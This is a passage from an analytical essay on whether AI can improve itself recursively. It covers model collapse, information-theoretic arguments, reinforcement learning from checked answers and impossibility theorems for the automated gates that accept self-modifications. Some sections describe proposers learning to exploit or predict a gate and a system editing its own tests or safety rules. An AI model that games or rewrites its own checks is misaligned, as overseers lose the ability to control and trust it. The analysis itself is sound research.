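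ChatGPT appeared three months after the book. According to Simon, Landgrebe and Smith had argued in an earlier paper that models of this type fail to capture nuance, context or the rules of syntax. He found it remarkable how sensitive to context the models had since become. By 2024 Landgrebe and Smith accepted that such programs produce syntactically correct text on a wide range of subjects, but still called them narrow because they can respond only to prompts related to their training material. They denied that anything had really changed. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) adds a chapter on the status of physics but keeps the core argument.

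Landgrebe and Smith wrote that narrow AI algorithms such as AlphaGo cannot find novel solutions to problems they haven't met before. Programs have since solved a few open problems in mathematics and many small games that come without instructions, which weakens that claim. Landgrebe and Smith may not accept the games as evidence, because they use the philosopher Max Scheler's definition of intelligent behaviour, which requires solving a new problem suddenly, without trial and error. But people also have to experiment in those games, as does a scientist with a new instrument.

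AlphaFold 2 is a harder case for them, because proteins fold inside living cells, which are complex systems. The program predicts a protein's final shape without following the whole folding process. Landgrebe admires it, but says that it works because evolution has reused the same folding patterns, and that it does worse on proteins from families in which nobody has yet determined a structure. This reliance on repeated patterns limits the program, but it also explains how the program can be useful without an adequate model of the cell. Human behaviour has many regularities too, which a program might exploit in the same way.

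In the same reply, Landgrebe and Smith insist on their third premise, that engineers can build a device to given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. But they seem to undermine it by conceding that the testing scheme a machine needs does not have to be mathematical. They give the example of car and aircraft tyres, whose braking by friction has no mathematical model. If engineers can make dependable tyres by testing them, they might make capable AI systems by testing too.

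The argument does apply to guarantees. If nobody can predict how the world will behave, nobody can prove that a car or a chatbot will act properly in every situation it may meet, and tests cover only some of those situations. Nobody can prove this about a human driver either, and we license people to drive after a test that lasts less than an hour.

Landgrebe and Smith's examples of what no machine will do include looking after young children in a playground and answering a heckler with a witty reply. But a machine that can do neither could still design better computer chips than any engineer, and Good's argument depends on that sort of ability.

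## Programs that learn from their own output, since 2019

A machine that designs better machines needs a source of knowledge. Language models got most of theirs from text that people wrote, but the supply of that text is limited. Programs can generate unlimited text, so developers would like models to learn from their own output. Some critics think information theory rules this out as a route to superintelligence, for much the same reason that a photocopy of a photocopy is never sharper than the original.

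### The data-processing inequality

The engineer Eric Holloway made the argument in 2019 in Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Processing a set of data cannot increase the information it holds about anything.
2. AI programs process data, so they cannot add information either.
3. To improve, AI therefore needs more data, and the speed of computers limits how fast it can take them in.
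4. Computers got faster because the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, and transistors cannot shrink for ever.
5. So improvement will stop or bring ever smaller returns, and unlimited self-improving AI is impossible.

Step 1 is a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports the result. The toss holds 1 bit of information, and the report conveys about 0.53 bits of it. A newspaper that has only the report can rewrite it, summarise it or print a million copies, but its readers will never learn more than 0.53 bits about the toss. In general, if Z depends on X only through Y, then

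I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing tells us about another.

Holloway's last two steps are forecasts about chips, and the theorem doesn't support them. Developers can buy more chips or write faster programs even if transistors stop shrinking. The theorem also applies to people, if brains work by processing what the senses deliver. Einstein worked out special relativity from results other physicists already had, without doing his own experiments, so a theorem that ruled out that kind of progress for machines would have ruled it out for him too.

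### Finding what the data already imply

The rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, so by Claude Shannon's 1948 measure of information, those moves contain none beyond the rules. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the theorems of arithmetic likewise contain hardly any information beyond the axioms. Yet by the time Holloway wrote, AlphaZero had learned to play chess superbly from the rules alone.

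The inequality takes no account of the work of finding things out. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a simple example, which we can picture as a key in one of n drawers. The chest of drawers as a whole determines where the key is. But someone who has opened only b drawers has learned, on average,

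log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

bits about its position. With 1,024 drawers, that is 0 bits at the start, 5.5 bits after 512 drawers and 10 bits at the end. The contents of the chest never change, and the searcher breaks no law of information by learning more about them.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information that depends on how much computing a learner can do. Given some data X and a time limit T, they look for the program P that runs within the limit and makes this sum as small as possible:

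|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. Finzi and colleagues call |P| for the best program the "epiplexity" of the data. It measures the structure that a learner with this much time can find, while the second term measures what still looks random to that learner. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them better than guessing. The string 010101... also has almost none, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly.

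By this measure, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret number, say 128 bits long, into a million bits that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. By Shannon's measure, the result still contains 128 bits of information, but for an observer limited to fast programs it contains nearly a million bits of randomness. Because randomness is no use to a learner, Finzi and colleagues also looked for cases in which computation creates structure.

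Researchers trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained the models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly because there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as they got more computing time, and learned a great deal of structure. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so we can't judge how much a model can learn from a program's output by the program's length or the computation it needs.

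Finzi and colleagues' estimates of epiplexity are rough. They use two methods, one of which typically gives results several times larger than the other, although both mostly rank datasets in the same order. Epiplexity also measures how much structure a learner absorbs, whether or not that structure is useful for other tasks. The work therefore removes the supposed proof that a model can't teach itself to be more intelligent, but it doesn't prove that a model can.

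### Where the inequality does apply

Some knowledge doesn't follow from anything a computer already holds. Suppose researchers measure 100 people to estimate the average height in a country, where heights have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Their estimate will typically be wrong by about 1 centimetre. If they then fit a model to those 100 people and generate 10,000 artificial ones, the typical error will still be about 1 centimetre, rather than the 0.1 centimetres they could expect from 10,000 real people, because the artificial people inherit the original error. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a general result: a synthetic sample never contains more information about the population than the real sample behind it. If the researchers generate only 100 artificial people, the estimate gets worse. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*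 (2024) cites an earlier result that the variance doubles, which raises the typical error to about 1.4 centimetres.

A program in a sealed room could therefore keep learning about chess or prime numbers for centuries, but it would learn nothing new about how tall people are. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The inequality limits a training process only if nothing correlated with the subject enters from outside. Measurements count as outside information, as do the verdicts of a checker that doesn't depend on the model, but random choices inside the program don't.

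### Model collapse

Training a model on its own output can also make it worse. In the best-known experiments, published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new texts, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. The models first lost rare words and facts, and later produced nonsense. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Researchers call this model collapse, and many commentators took it to mean that AI models would get worse as they trained on the text that AI was adding to the internet.

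In those experiments each new set of texts replaced most or all of the old one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that on the internet new text usually joins the old. They trained several small language models on children's stories, and at each round either replaced the stories with the model's own or added the new ones to the pile. With replacement, the models' errors on stories they had not seen grew from round to round. With accumulation, the errors stayed level or fell. The accumulating models had more to read, so the researchers also tried replacing the old stories with larger and larger sets of new ones. The models still got worse, only more slowly. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "original" would be a better word.)

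A model that generates pictures of faces did less well. When the researchers replaced its data, it ended up producing nearly the same face every time. When they let the data accumulate, it still slowly got worse and stopped drawing details such as glasses.

For simple statistical models the mathematics is easy to follow. Suppose every round adds a batch of the same size. In round n the new batch is 1/n of the total, so a random error in it shifts the fitted model by only 1/n as much as it would on its own, and it adds only 1/n² as much to the expected squared error. The total after many rounds depends on how the developers treat the data:

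| What happens to the data | Expected squared error, as a multiple of the first model's | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| New data replace old | 1 + 1 + 1 + ... | Grows steadily |
| Ever larger sets of new data replace old | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... | Grows slowly, without limit |
| New data join old | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... | Never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 |

The share of original data in the accumulating pile falls towards zero, yet the error stays within a fixed limit.

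By contrast, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, for a related class of models, that collapse generally persists when developers mix real and synthetic data, unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small. The results conflict mostly because the papers define collapse differently. In *Strong Model Collapse*, a model has collapsed if the synthetic data leave it worse than real data alone would have, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that keeps growing. A model whose error settles at 1.6 times the original has therefore collapsed only by the first definition. *Position* (2025) also objects to a common misreading of earlier work, arguing that a constant share of real data is enough to prevent runaway errors but isn't necessary.

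Developers also keep collecting new data, which the early experiments left out. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that collapse does not occur if new real data get more than a certain weight in each round of training. By 2026 the evidence supported the modest conclusion that developers will ruin their models if they throw away their original data and never collect more, and that they have no reason to do either.

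### Zenil's equations

A model that avoids collapse has only stayed about as good as it was, and an intelligence explosion needs models that get better. Hector Zenil, who works on the theory of computation at King's College London, published an argument in January 2026 that recursive training leads the other way. It describes each generation as a mixture:

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

P is the set of probabilities of outputs in a fixed outside source, such as human text, and Qₜ is the set of probabilities that the model of generation t gives them. The weight of the outside source in generation t is αₜ. Zenil argued that as models produce more and more of their own training data, αₜ falls to zero, and the models must then lose diversity and drift randomly away from the truth.

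In the later version, written with Abicumaran Uthamacumaran and Luan Ozelim, he corrects this as too strong. Suppose the right answer to some question is "yes" half the time and a model says "yes" 80 per cent of the time, a gap of 30 points. Each round multiplies the gap by 1 − αₜ. If αₜ is always 0.1, the gap shrinks to about 3 points in 22 rounds. If αₜ falls to zero as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap still shrinks towards zero, reaching 0.3 points after 99 rounds. If αₜ falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never gets below 15 points. Whether the model comes to match the source depends on whether the weights αₜ add up to an unlimited total, which they can do even as the outside share falls to zero.

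Those figures assume unlimited samples. Zenil and colleagues show that when samples are limited, a model with no outside source loses diversity, which they define as the chance that two random draws differ. Suppose each generation copies the frequencies in 1,000 samples from the last. Two draws from the new model have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the same sample, in which case they cannot differ. Otherwise, they are as likely to differ as two draws from the previous model. Expected diversity therefore falls by 0.1% each generation and halves in about 693 generations.

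The same process causes the drift. A model that starts with "yes" and "no" at 50 per cent each will typically be about 1.6 percentage points off after one round. The next generation learns the new frequencies, so nothing corrects the error. Eventually the model gives only one of the two answers, and which one is a matter of chance. Biologists call this genetic drift, which can spread a gene through a small population even if the gene is useless.

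A constant share of fresh data stops the decline. If each of the 1,000 samples has a 1 per cent chance of coming from the outside source, and the model initially matches that source, expected diversity settles at about 95 per cent of its original level. Even a 0.1 per cent chance, or about one fresh sample a round, keeps it at two thirds. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) similarly argues that, for data that follow a bell curve, replacing all the data with model output leads to collapse, but even 1 per cent of real data changes the outcome.

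Without fresh data, diversity declines slowly on average. With a million samples a round, it would take about 693,000 rounds to halve. Rare items can disappear much sooner. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing among 1,000 samples, and once lost it cannot return. Zenil and colleagues say their equations describe simple resampling, not the training of a real network, which also makes other kinds of errors.

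Their more important result is that imitation alone gives a model no direction in which to improve, so a separate standard has to supply one. If a new model R learns by imitating samples from an old model Q, its average loss is the entropy of Q plus a term that measures how far R is from Q. The loss is lowest when that term is zero, and R is then an exact copy of Q. A worse imitation would differ from Q, but nothing makes those differences improvements.

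### From the equations to the singularity

According to the paper's subtitle, self-improvement and the singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". This conclusion is weaker than it would be if only people could provide the missing ingredient. Zenil and colleagues accept outside correction from sensor readings, failed experiments, simulators that obey known physics, conversations with other agents, and programs that check proofs. In their sense, a signal is external if its correctness doesn't depend on the model, so a proof checker can qualify even if it runs on the same computer as the model. A machine with a laboratory and a proof checker could therefore have plenty of external signal without people.

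The term "symbolic model synthesis" is just as broad. It means building explicit models, such as programs, equations or causal diagrams, and testing what follows from them. A neural network that learned to do this would satisfy the requirement, and Zenil and colleagues say that the developers of Fable and Astra, two of the leading systems of 2026, have already adopted such methods. Their theorem therefore rules out an intelligence explosion in a system that only imitates itself, and they give no date or probability for the singularity. Good did not have such a system in mind, since designing a better machine involves finding out whether the design works.

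The same limit applies to people. Scholars who only copied one another's books would gradually lose rare facts and accumulate errors, as medieval copyists did.

Zenil and colleagues say their thesis about closed loops would be refuted by a system that only imitates its own output but keeps making discoveries, in one field after another, that outsiders can confirm. This answers a possible complaint that the thesis has become too hard to refute, because a defender can attribute any system's improvement to some outside check. The test is fair, but the thesis is still not an argument against machines that check their work.

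Their own experiments show how much a check can do. They hid 48 simple rules, each of which generates a string of 0s and 1s, and let a program see the first eight digits. The program then made 14 updates in one of three ways:

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Rules found exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own current guess | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true digit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
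| The true digit at the position the program was least sure of | 100% | 100% |

In all three cases the program's beliefs agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so this consistency didn't show that it was making progress. The result demonstrates something predictable, since a program can hardly find a hidden rule without getting any information about it. The program's list of candidates also always included the right rule, which scientists can't count on.

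Zenil and colleagues favour methods that give more weight to shorter programs, following an ideal of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. In a companion experiment, they kept the evidence fixed at 16 digits and let the predictor consider longer and longer programs that fitted it. Its accuracy rose without new data, which supports their point about computation. But the predictor was more accurate when it weighted all the fitting programs equally (74.8 per cent) than when it favoured the shorter ones (65.4 per cent).

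### Learning from checked answers

In reinforcement learning, developers can use a program to mark each of a model's attempts at a problem right or wrong. The model is then trained toward the attempts that pass rather than all of its output, so the argument that it gains nothing by imitating itself doesn't apply. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford used a version of this method to train a language model on those of its own explanations that had ended in the right answer.

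In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero on automatically marked problems in mathematics and programming, without showing it worked solutions at this stage. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. However, it had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, and people had supplied the problems and the answers. A proof checker removes the need for known answers. DeepMind's AlphaProof practised on millions of statements in the proof language Lean, and in 2024 it solved three of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

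Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University questioned such results in 2025. They tested models before and after this kind of training, allowing many attempts at each problem. The models solved at least as many problems before the training as after it. Training seemed to make the models find answers more reliably without extending the range of problems they could solve.

Greater reliability can still extend that range indirectly. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right 1 time in 100. It will complete the proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises its success at each step to 1 in 2, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. The checker can then pick out the complete proofs, and the model can learn from them in the next round. Experiments would have to show whether this continues for many rounds. The comparison by Yue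 and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it covers only one stage of training.

A mark of right or wrong also carries little information, at most 1 bit. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, each mark carries only about 0.01 bits on average, and if it never succeeds, it learns nothing from the marks. A model therefore needs problems just beyond its ability, and harder ones as it improves. In Zenil's experiment, the program that chose its own questions needed about 5 on average, compared with 7 when the questions were random, so a more capable learner may learn more from each check.

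Many kinds of work have no quick check. Nobody can check a business strategy or advice to a friend the way Lean checks a proof, and a drug trial may take years. Developers often use another model as the judge instead, which helps only if the judge doesn't share the mistakes of the model it is judging. When Zenil and colleagues compared 26 language models on a digit-prediction task, the correlation between models' errors was 0.47 within the same family and 0.29 across different families. They describe this result as exploratory, and the task was narrow, but even the lower figure suggests that a judge from another family may miss some of the same errors.

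Only some improvements in the design of AI systems can be measured automatically. A program can test whether new code runs faster, or whether a new network predicts unseen text better, thousands of times a day without human help. It has no comparable way to measure whether the new network is better at judging which research to do next.

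## Whether a program can tell that a change is an improvement

A system that proposed a thousand changes to its own code every day would produce far more than people could review, so another program, the gate, would have to decide which ones to keep. The gate might run a set of tests, or it might be a second language model that reviews the changes. Critics who argue from Rice's theorem think no gate can do this properly, because no program can decide for all programs whether they behave in a given way.

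*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) contains the most exact version of this argument. The researchers claim no new mathematical techniques, only an exact statement of what existing ones imply for systems that improve themselves. The paper includes a Lean version of its three main theorems, so any weakness is more likely to be in how well the definitions match real systems than in the proofs.

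### What a gate should guarantee

Let p be the current version of a system and q a proposed replacement. Every program has a true score, J, which measures how good it is, and q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). There may be no way to compute J, since it can depend on what the program would do over an unlimited time. A gate, V, reads the texts of p and q, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects q.

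Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can be both sound, accepting only improvements, and complete, accepting every improvement. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

### A candidate that defeats any gate

Their proof uses a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when its input is 0. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose that V is a sound and complete gate for this score. Then:

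1. Let p be a program that just outputs 0. It scores 0, so any program that scores 1 is an improvement on it.
2. Let q be a program that runs V on p and on q's own text. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1.
3. Since V always finishes, q always outputs something.
4. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores 0. V has accepted a program that is no better than p, so V is not sound.
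5. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and scores 1. V has rejected an improvement, so V is not complete.

The candidate q is bad if the gate accepts it and good if the gate rejects it. In step 2, q needs access to its own text. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this is always possible, and programs that print their own text use the same trick.

The proof also works for almost any other score. The score only has to depend on what a program does, not on how it is written, and some program has to score higher than another. Then q can behave like the worse program if V accepts q, and like the better one if V rejects q.

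People can face the same difficulty. An employee might work hard as long as his firm doesn't promote him, but do nothing if it does. A board that has to decide whether to promote him will be wrong either way, even if its judgement is not computable. So this limit applies to human reviewers as much as to automatic ones.

The proof shows that every gate misjudges some program, but not that a gate must prevent any useful behaviour from being accepted. When V rejects q, q does exactly what a one-line program that outputs 1 would do. Whoever wrote q could have submitted that program instead, and a sensible gate would have accepted it. The same is true of other scores, because q has to contain the better program in order to imitate it.

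### Searching, tossing coins and keeping secrets

A self-improving system doesn't have to judge every candidate correctly, as long as it finds one good change at a time. So Moser and colleagues also consider a searcher, which receives the code of a program that generates a list of proposals. The searcher has to return an improvement from the list, or "none" if there isn't one. This looks easier than judging every candidate, and Rice's theorem does not directly cover it.

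The second theorem establishes that no searcher can do this for every list. For any searcher, there is a list that starts with a trick program q and continues with endless copies of the current version p. The trick program works out what the searcher returns for this list. If the answer is q, then q outputs 0. Otherwise it outputs 1. The searcher fails whatever it does:

- If it returns q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement.
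- If it returns a copy of p, that is obviously no improvement on p.
- If it returns "none", then q outputs 1, and the searcher has missed an improvement.

A proposer that was trying to help would also offer some ordinary candidates, so it would not produce such a list. The theorem matters more if the proposer has learned to exploit the gate.

Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, for the same reason it doesn't help with the halting problem. If such a gate gave the right verdict with probability at least two-thirds for every pair of programs, a program that makes no random choices could use it to give the right verdict every time, which is impossible.

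Developers could also keep the gate's code secret. A proposer without the code can't construct q deliberately, but q still exists, so the gate can't guarantee a right verdict on every candidate. A proposer may also learn to predict the gate by asking it questions, seeing which proposals it accepts, or reading the reviewer's comments. Secrecy may still be more useful in practice than in theory. Keeping exam questions secret, for example, guarantees nothing but makes exams much more informative.

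A gate that stores earlier proposals and changes its standards has the same problem, because for each state of its memory there is a candidate that it classifies wrongly. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automatic loop. A person may well have information that the gate lacks, but the example of the firm with the difficult employee shows that human judgement isn't guaranteed to be right either.

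### The cost of demanding proof

A gate that accepts a change only with a proof that it is an improvement can be both sound and useful. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine works this way. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements, and the simple score from the first theorem illustrates why.

Let q be the one-line program that outputs 1. It is an improvement on p if and only if p never outputs 1, so the difficulty is in proving this about p. If the gate's axioms could prove every true case, we could decide whether any program p outputs 1 by running p while searching for a proof that it never does. That problem is as hard as the halting problem, which no program can solve, so the axioms can't prove some true cases. There must be infinitely many of these. If there were only finitely many, we could add them to the gate as a list, and it would then cover every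 true case, which the same argument shows is impossible.

### Gates with limits

Real tests have time limits. A program's measured score is its score on a test limited to T steps, so it scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps. The third theorem is about a searcher that uses this score, looks at no more than B proposals, and spends no more than a fixed number of steps generating each one.

The searcher tests the current version, then generates and tests the proposals one by one and returns the first with a higher measured score. With limits of 1,000 steps for each test, 500 steps for generating each proposal and 20 proposals, it runs other programs for at most 1,000 + 20 × 1,500 = 31,000 steps. It always finishes, any program it returns has a higher measured score than the current version, and it always finds such a program if there is one within its limits.

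This guarantee shows that the impossibility comes from judging programs without a time limit, though it may sound empty because a gate that reports its own measurement can hardly be wrong. The limits can be as long as the developers' resources allow, and they can differ between candidates, provided that the gate can compute them in advance.

The trick program, q, now runs out of time, because it has to run the gate to get the verdict, and the gate has to run q. Suppose q could finish in 900 steps. The gate would need at least 900 steps to run q, and q would need more than that to run the gate, so q could not finish in 900. The same reasoning rules out every number up to the limit of 1,000. The gate therefore stops the test after 1,000 steps, gives q a measured score of 0, and doesn't accept it. If q keeps running after that, it finishes its own run of the gate, gets the verdict that it was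 not accepted, and outputs 1. Its true score is then 1, so the gate is right about the measured score but wrong about the true one.

Some tests have a system act in a simulated world. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can compute the exact average score on such a test if the number of steps is limited, there are finitely many possible actions and observations, all the probabilities and rewards are fractions, and the system has limited time for each action. But if the system might see any of 10 things at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible histories to add up, which makes computing the exact score intractable. A real gate would therefore run a sample of histories and accept a change only if it seemed better by a clear margin.

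### Five updates that make a program worse

Limits on testing protect a gate from self-referring candidates, but Moser and colleagues show that these limits allow another kind of failure. Suppose a program has ten tasks and the test allows one minute for each. The original program gets every task right but takes just over a minute on each, so its measured score is 0 although its true score is 10.

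The first update makes the program solve one task instantly and give up on another, leaving the remaining eight as they were. The measured score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 9. Four more updates of the same kind give this result:

| Updates accepted | Right in time (measured score) | Right but too late | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
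| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update loses two slow correct answers and gains one fast one. The gate accepts all five updates, and the measured score does rise each time. None of these programs refers to itself or tries to deceive anyone. A firm that judged its engineers only by how many problems they solved on the same day might similarly lose its ability to solve difficult ones.

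In this example, the damage can't go on indefinitely. An answer that is right within a minute counts towards both scores, so the true score can't be lower than the measured one. Each accepted update raises the measured score by at least 1. After ten of them, the program would have ten fast right answers, and its true score would be back at 10.

A test that covers only some of the tasks is more dangerous. If a system can do a thousand tasks slowly and the gate tests ten of them, its measured score could rise from 0 to 10 while it lost the ability to do the other 990. Later rounds of the same test would do nothing to restore that ability. Some real tests also give marks for wrong answers, which makes the measured score unreliable even for the tasks they cover.

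Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit. In the example, a three-minute limit would reveal all the slow answers. Developers would also need to keep the original program, or at least its result on the long test, because they can recognize a score of 5 out of 10 as a loss only if they know that it used to be 10.

Such tests can add fairly little time. If an ordinary test has ten tasks and allows a minute for each, testing fifty updates takes up to 500 minutes. If the developers add one longer test after every fifty updates, with ten minutes for each task, that takes up to another 100 minutes, or 20 per cent more. Giving every update the longer test would take ten times as long as the ordinary tests.

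A longer time limit still excludes programs that need more time than it allows. The system that proposes the changes might also learn when the long tests take place and adapt to them. Moser and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how fast the true score could fall then. Holding the long tests at random times should make their timing harder to learn.

### Whether a system has to know itself

A gate that accepts or rejects changes is useful only if something proposes good ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a system can keep improving itself only if it can simulate its own operation well enough to see what to change, an ability they call introspection. They compare this requirement to von Neumann's critical size, below which a machine can build only machines simpler than itself.

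Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that reads its own text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and outputs a modified text, which then does the same. The limit is needed because no program could evaluate every modification without one. This avoids undecidability in the same way as the gate with limits. Their program could still make the five harmful updates without detecting any loss.

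Their central claim has a stronger and a weaker version. In the stronger version, systems below the threshold get worse or stop improving, and above it "each iteration yields genuine capability gains". They finally adopt the weaker version, a conjecture that introspection is necessary for sustained self-modification. They state that introspection doesn't guarantee rising performance, which also depends on how the system evaluates and chooses its changes.

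One of their theorems establishes that a program of their design can turn itself into any other program, including any worse one, in a finite number of steps. One procedure in their appendix goes through every possible string of symbols and accepts each in turn, which would take far too long to be useful. So the theorem shows that the program can eventually change any part of itself, but not that it would find a better version.

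Another theorem runs in the opposite direction. A self-contained program that can deliberately change every part of itself must include a complete description of itself and a way of reading it. This applies only to self-contained programs. Zhang and colleagues don't count copying a file as true self-reproduction, because the file relies on an operating system to do the copying. But AI systems run on computers with operating systems, so a system with the right permissions could read its own code from a disk whenever it needed to, without carrying a description inside itself.

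Zhang and colleagues cite work by Felix Binder and colleagues in which a language model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained to predict that behaviour. Siyuan Song and colleagues, however, tested 21 models on language tasks and found no such privileged access. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", a patchy and unreliable knowledge of themselves, and that nobody has shown that they have crossed the threshold. One reason they give is that a model has far too many weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, to fit into the text it can take in at once.

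Engineers can't read all of a model's weights either. They improve models by changing the training program, which is much shorter, and then training again. A system could design a better successor the same way, without detailed knowledge of its own weights. People have improved their own methods of thinking for thousands of years with hardly any knowledge of how their brains work. So Good's argument doesn't need a self-contained program that can change every part of itself, even if the conjecture is true of such programs.

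Zhang and colleagues draw a more useful conclusion about safety. If a program can rewrite all its own code, it can rewrite any safety rule in that code, so something the program cannot change has to enforce the rule from outside. The gate needs the same protection, because Moser's results about repeated updates assume the same test in every round, and if a system could edit its own test, editing the test might be easier than improving.

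### Certifying general intelligence

A system might also want to know whether it, or its successor, is generally intelligent. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this question has no answer until someone specifies a range of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and how much time and computing power the system may use. Given these, he sets nine conditions for artificial general intelligence. One of them, breadth, requires that

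Pr[performance on a random task ≥ θ] ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of tasks on which the system may fail. The other conditions concern such things as learning new tasks, combining skills and respecting constraints.

A system can therefore qualify for one mixture of tasks and not for another. This seems right, and it is true of people too, since an excellent lawyer may be helpless on a farm. The idea of superintelligence still has meaning, because a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all the intellectual work people do would qualify for a very wide range of mixtures.

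Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mixture can make a system lose its general intelligence. His theorem doesn't support this, because it requires a change larger than δ. If δ is 5 per cent, the proof works only if more than 5 per cent of the work shifts to tasks that the system can't do. A system that fails on 2 per cent of its tasks would still pass after any change that affected less than 3 per cent of the work. Only a system on the borderline could fail because of a tiny change.

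In his theorem about certification, he uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no program can decide, for every system, whether that system meets the nine conditions. He infers that plans for self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they rely on a system certifying its own general intelligence or its successor's. But Rice's theorem is about all programs, including those that run forever, whereas his definition covers only systems that stay within a fixed budget.

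Some people have also used Rice's theorem, a result about undecidability, to argue that nobody could verify a superintelligence's safety. Fox (2024) disputes this use of the theorem in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He conjectures that intelligence depends on running time as well as on outputs, which would put it outside the theorem's scope. If ChatGPT took a year over every reply, its answers would be the same, but people would probably think it less intelligent. Fox argues only that Rice's theorem leaves open whether anyone can decide which machines are intelligent or safe.

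The objection applies to Majumdar too. Suppose the breadth condition covers 1,000 equally common tasks, a program can mark the answers, and every system must finish each task within a fixed time. A certifier can then run the system on all 1,000 and count its passes. If the list of tasks is endless, the certifier can run enough of them to cover 99.9 per cent of the work. This will show whether the system meets the requirement, unless its success rate is within about 0.1 percentage points of it. Such a test could be extremely slow, but that would not make the question undecidable.

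A self-improving system can discover that a new version solves more problems than the old one without having to certify that either is generally intelligent. Majumdar allows for this, and says that his framework "does not argue against progress in artificial intelligence".

### How accurate a gate has to be

Moser and colleagues also say that their impossibility theorems "do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur." The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible change from every possible source, but a gate could still find many real improvements, even if it misses others and occasionally accepts a change for the worse.

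Whether such a gate is good enough depends on the mix of good and bad changes it receives. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, of which 50 would each raise its true score by one point and 950 would each lower it by the same amount. A gate that accepts 60 per cent of the good changes and 1 per cent of the bad ones will let through 30 good changes and, on average, 9.5 bad ones. The system gains about 20 points, although its gate is neither sound nor complete.

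Now suppose the easy improvements have run out, and only 10 of the next 1,000 changes are good. The same gate accepts 6 good changes and about 10 bad ones, so the system gets slightly worse. For the system to break even, the gate would have to accept only about 0.6 per cent of bad changes instead of 1 per cent. If good ideas become rarer as a system improves, its gate has to become more accurate just to keep the system from getting worse. No theorem about computability determines how rare good changes will be or how accurate a gate can become, so developers have to find out by experiment.

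## What self-improving systems achieved and where they stalled, 2025–2026

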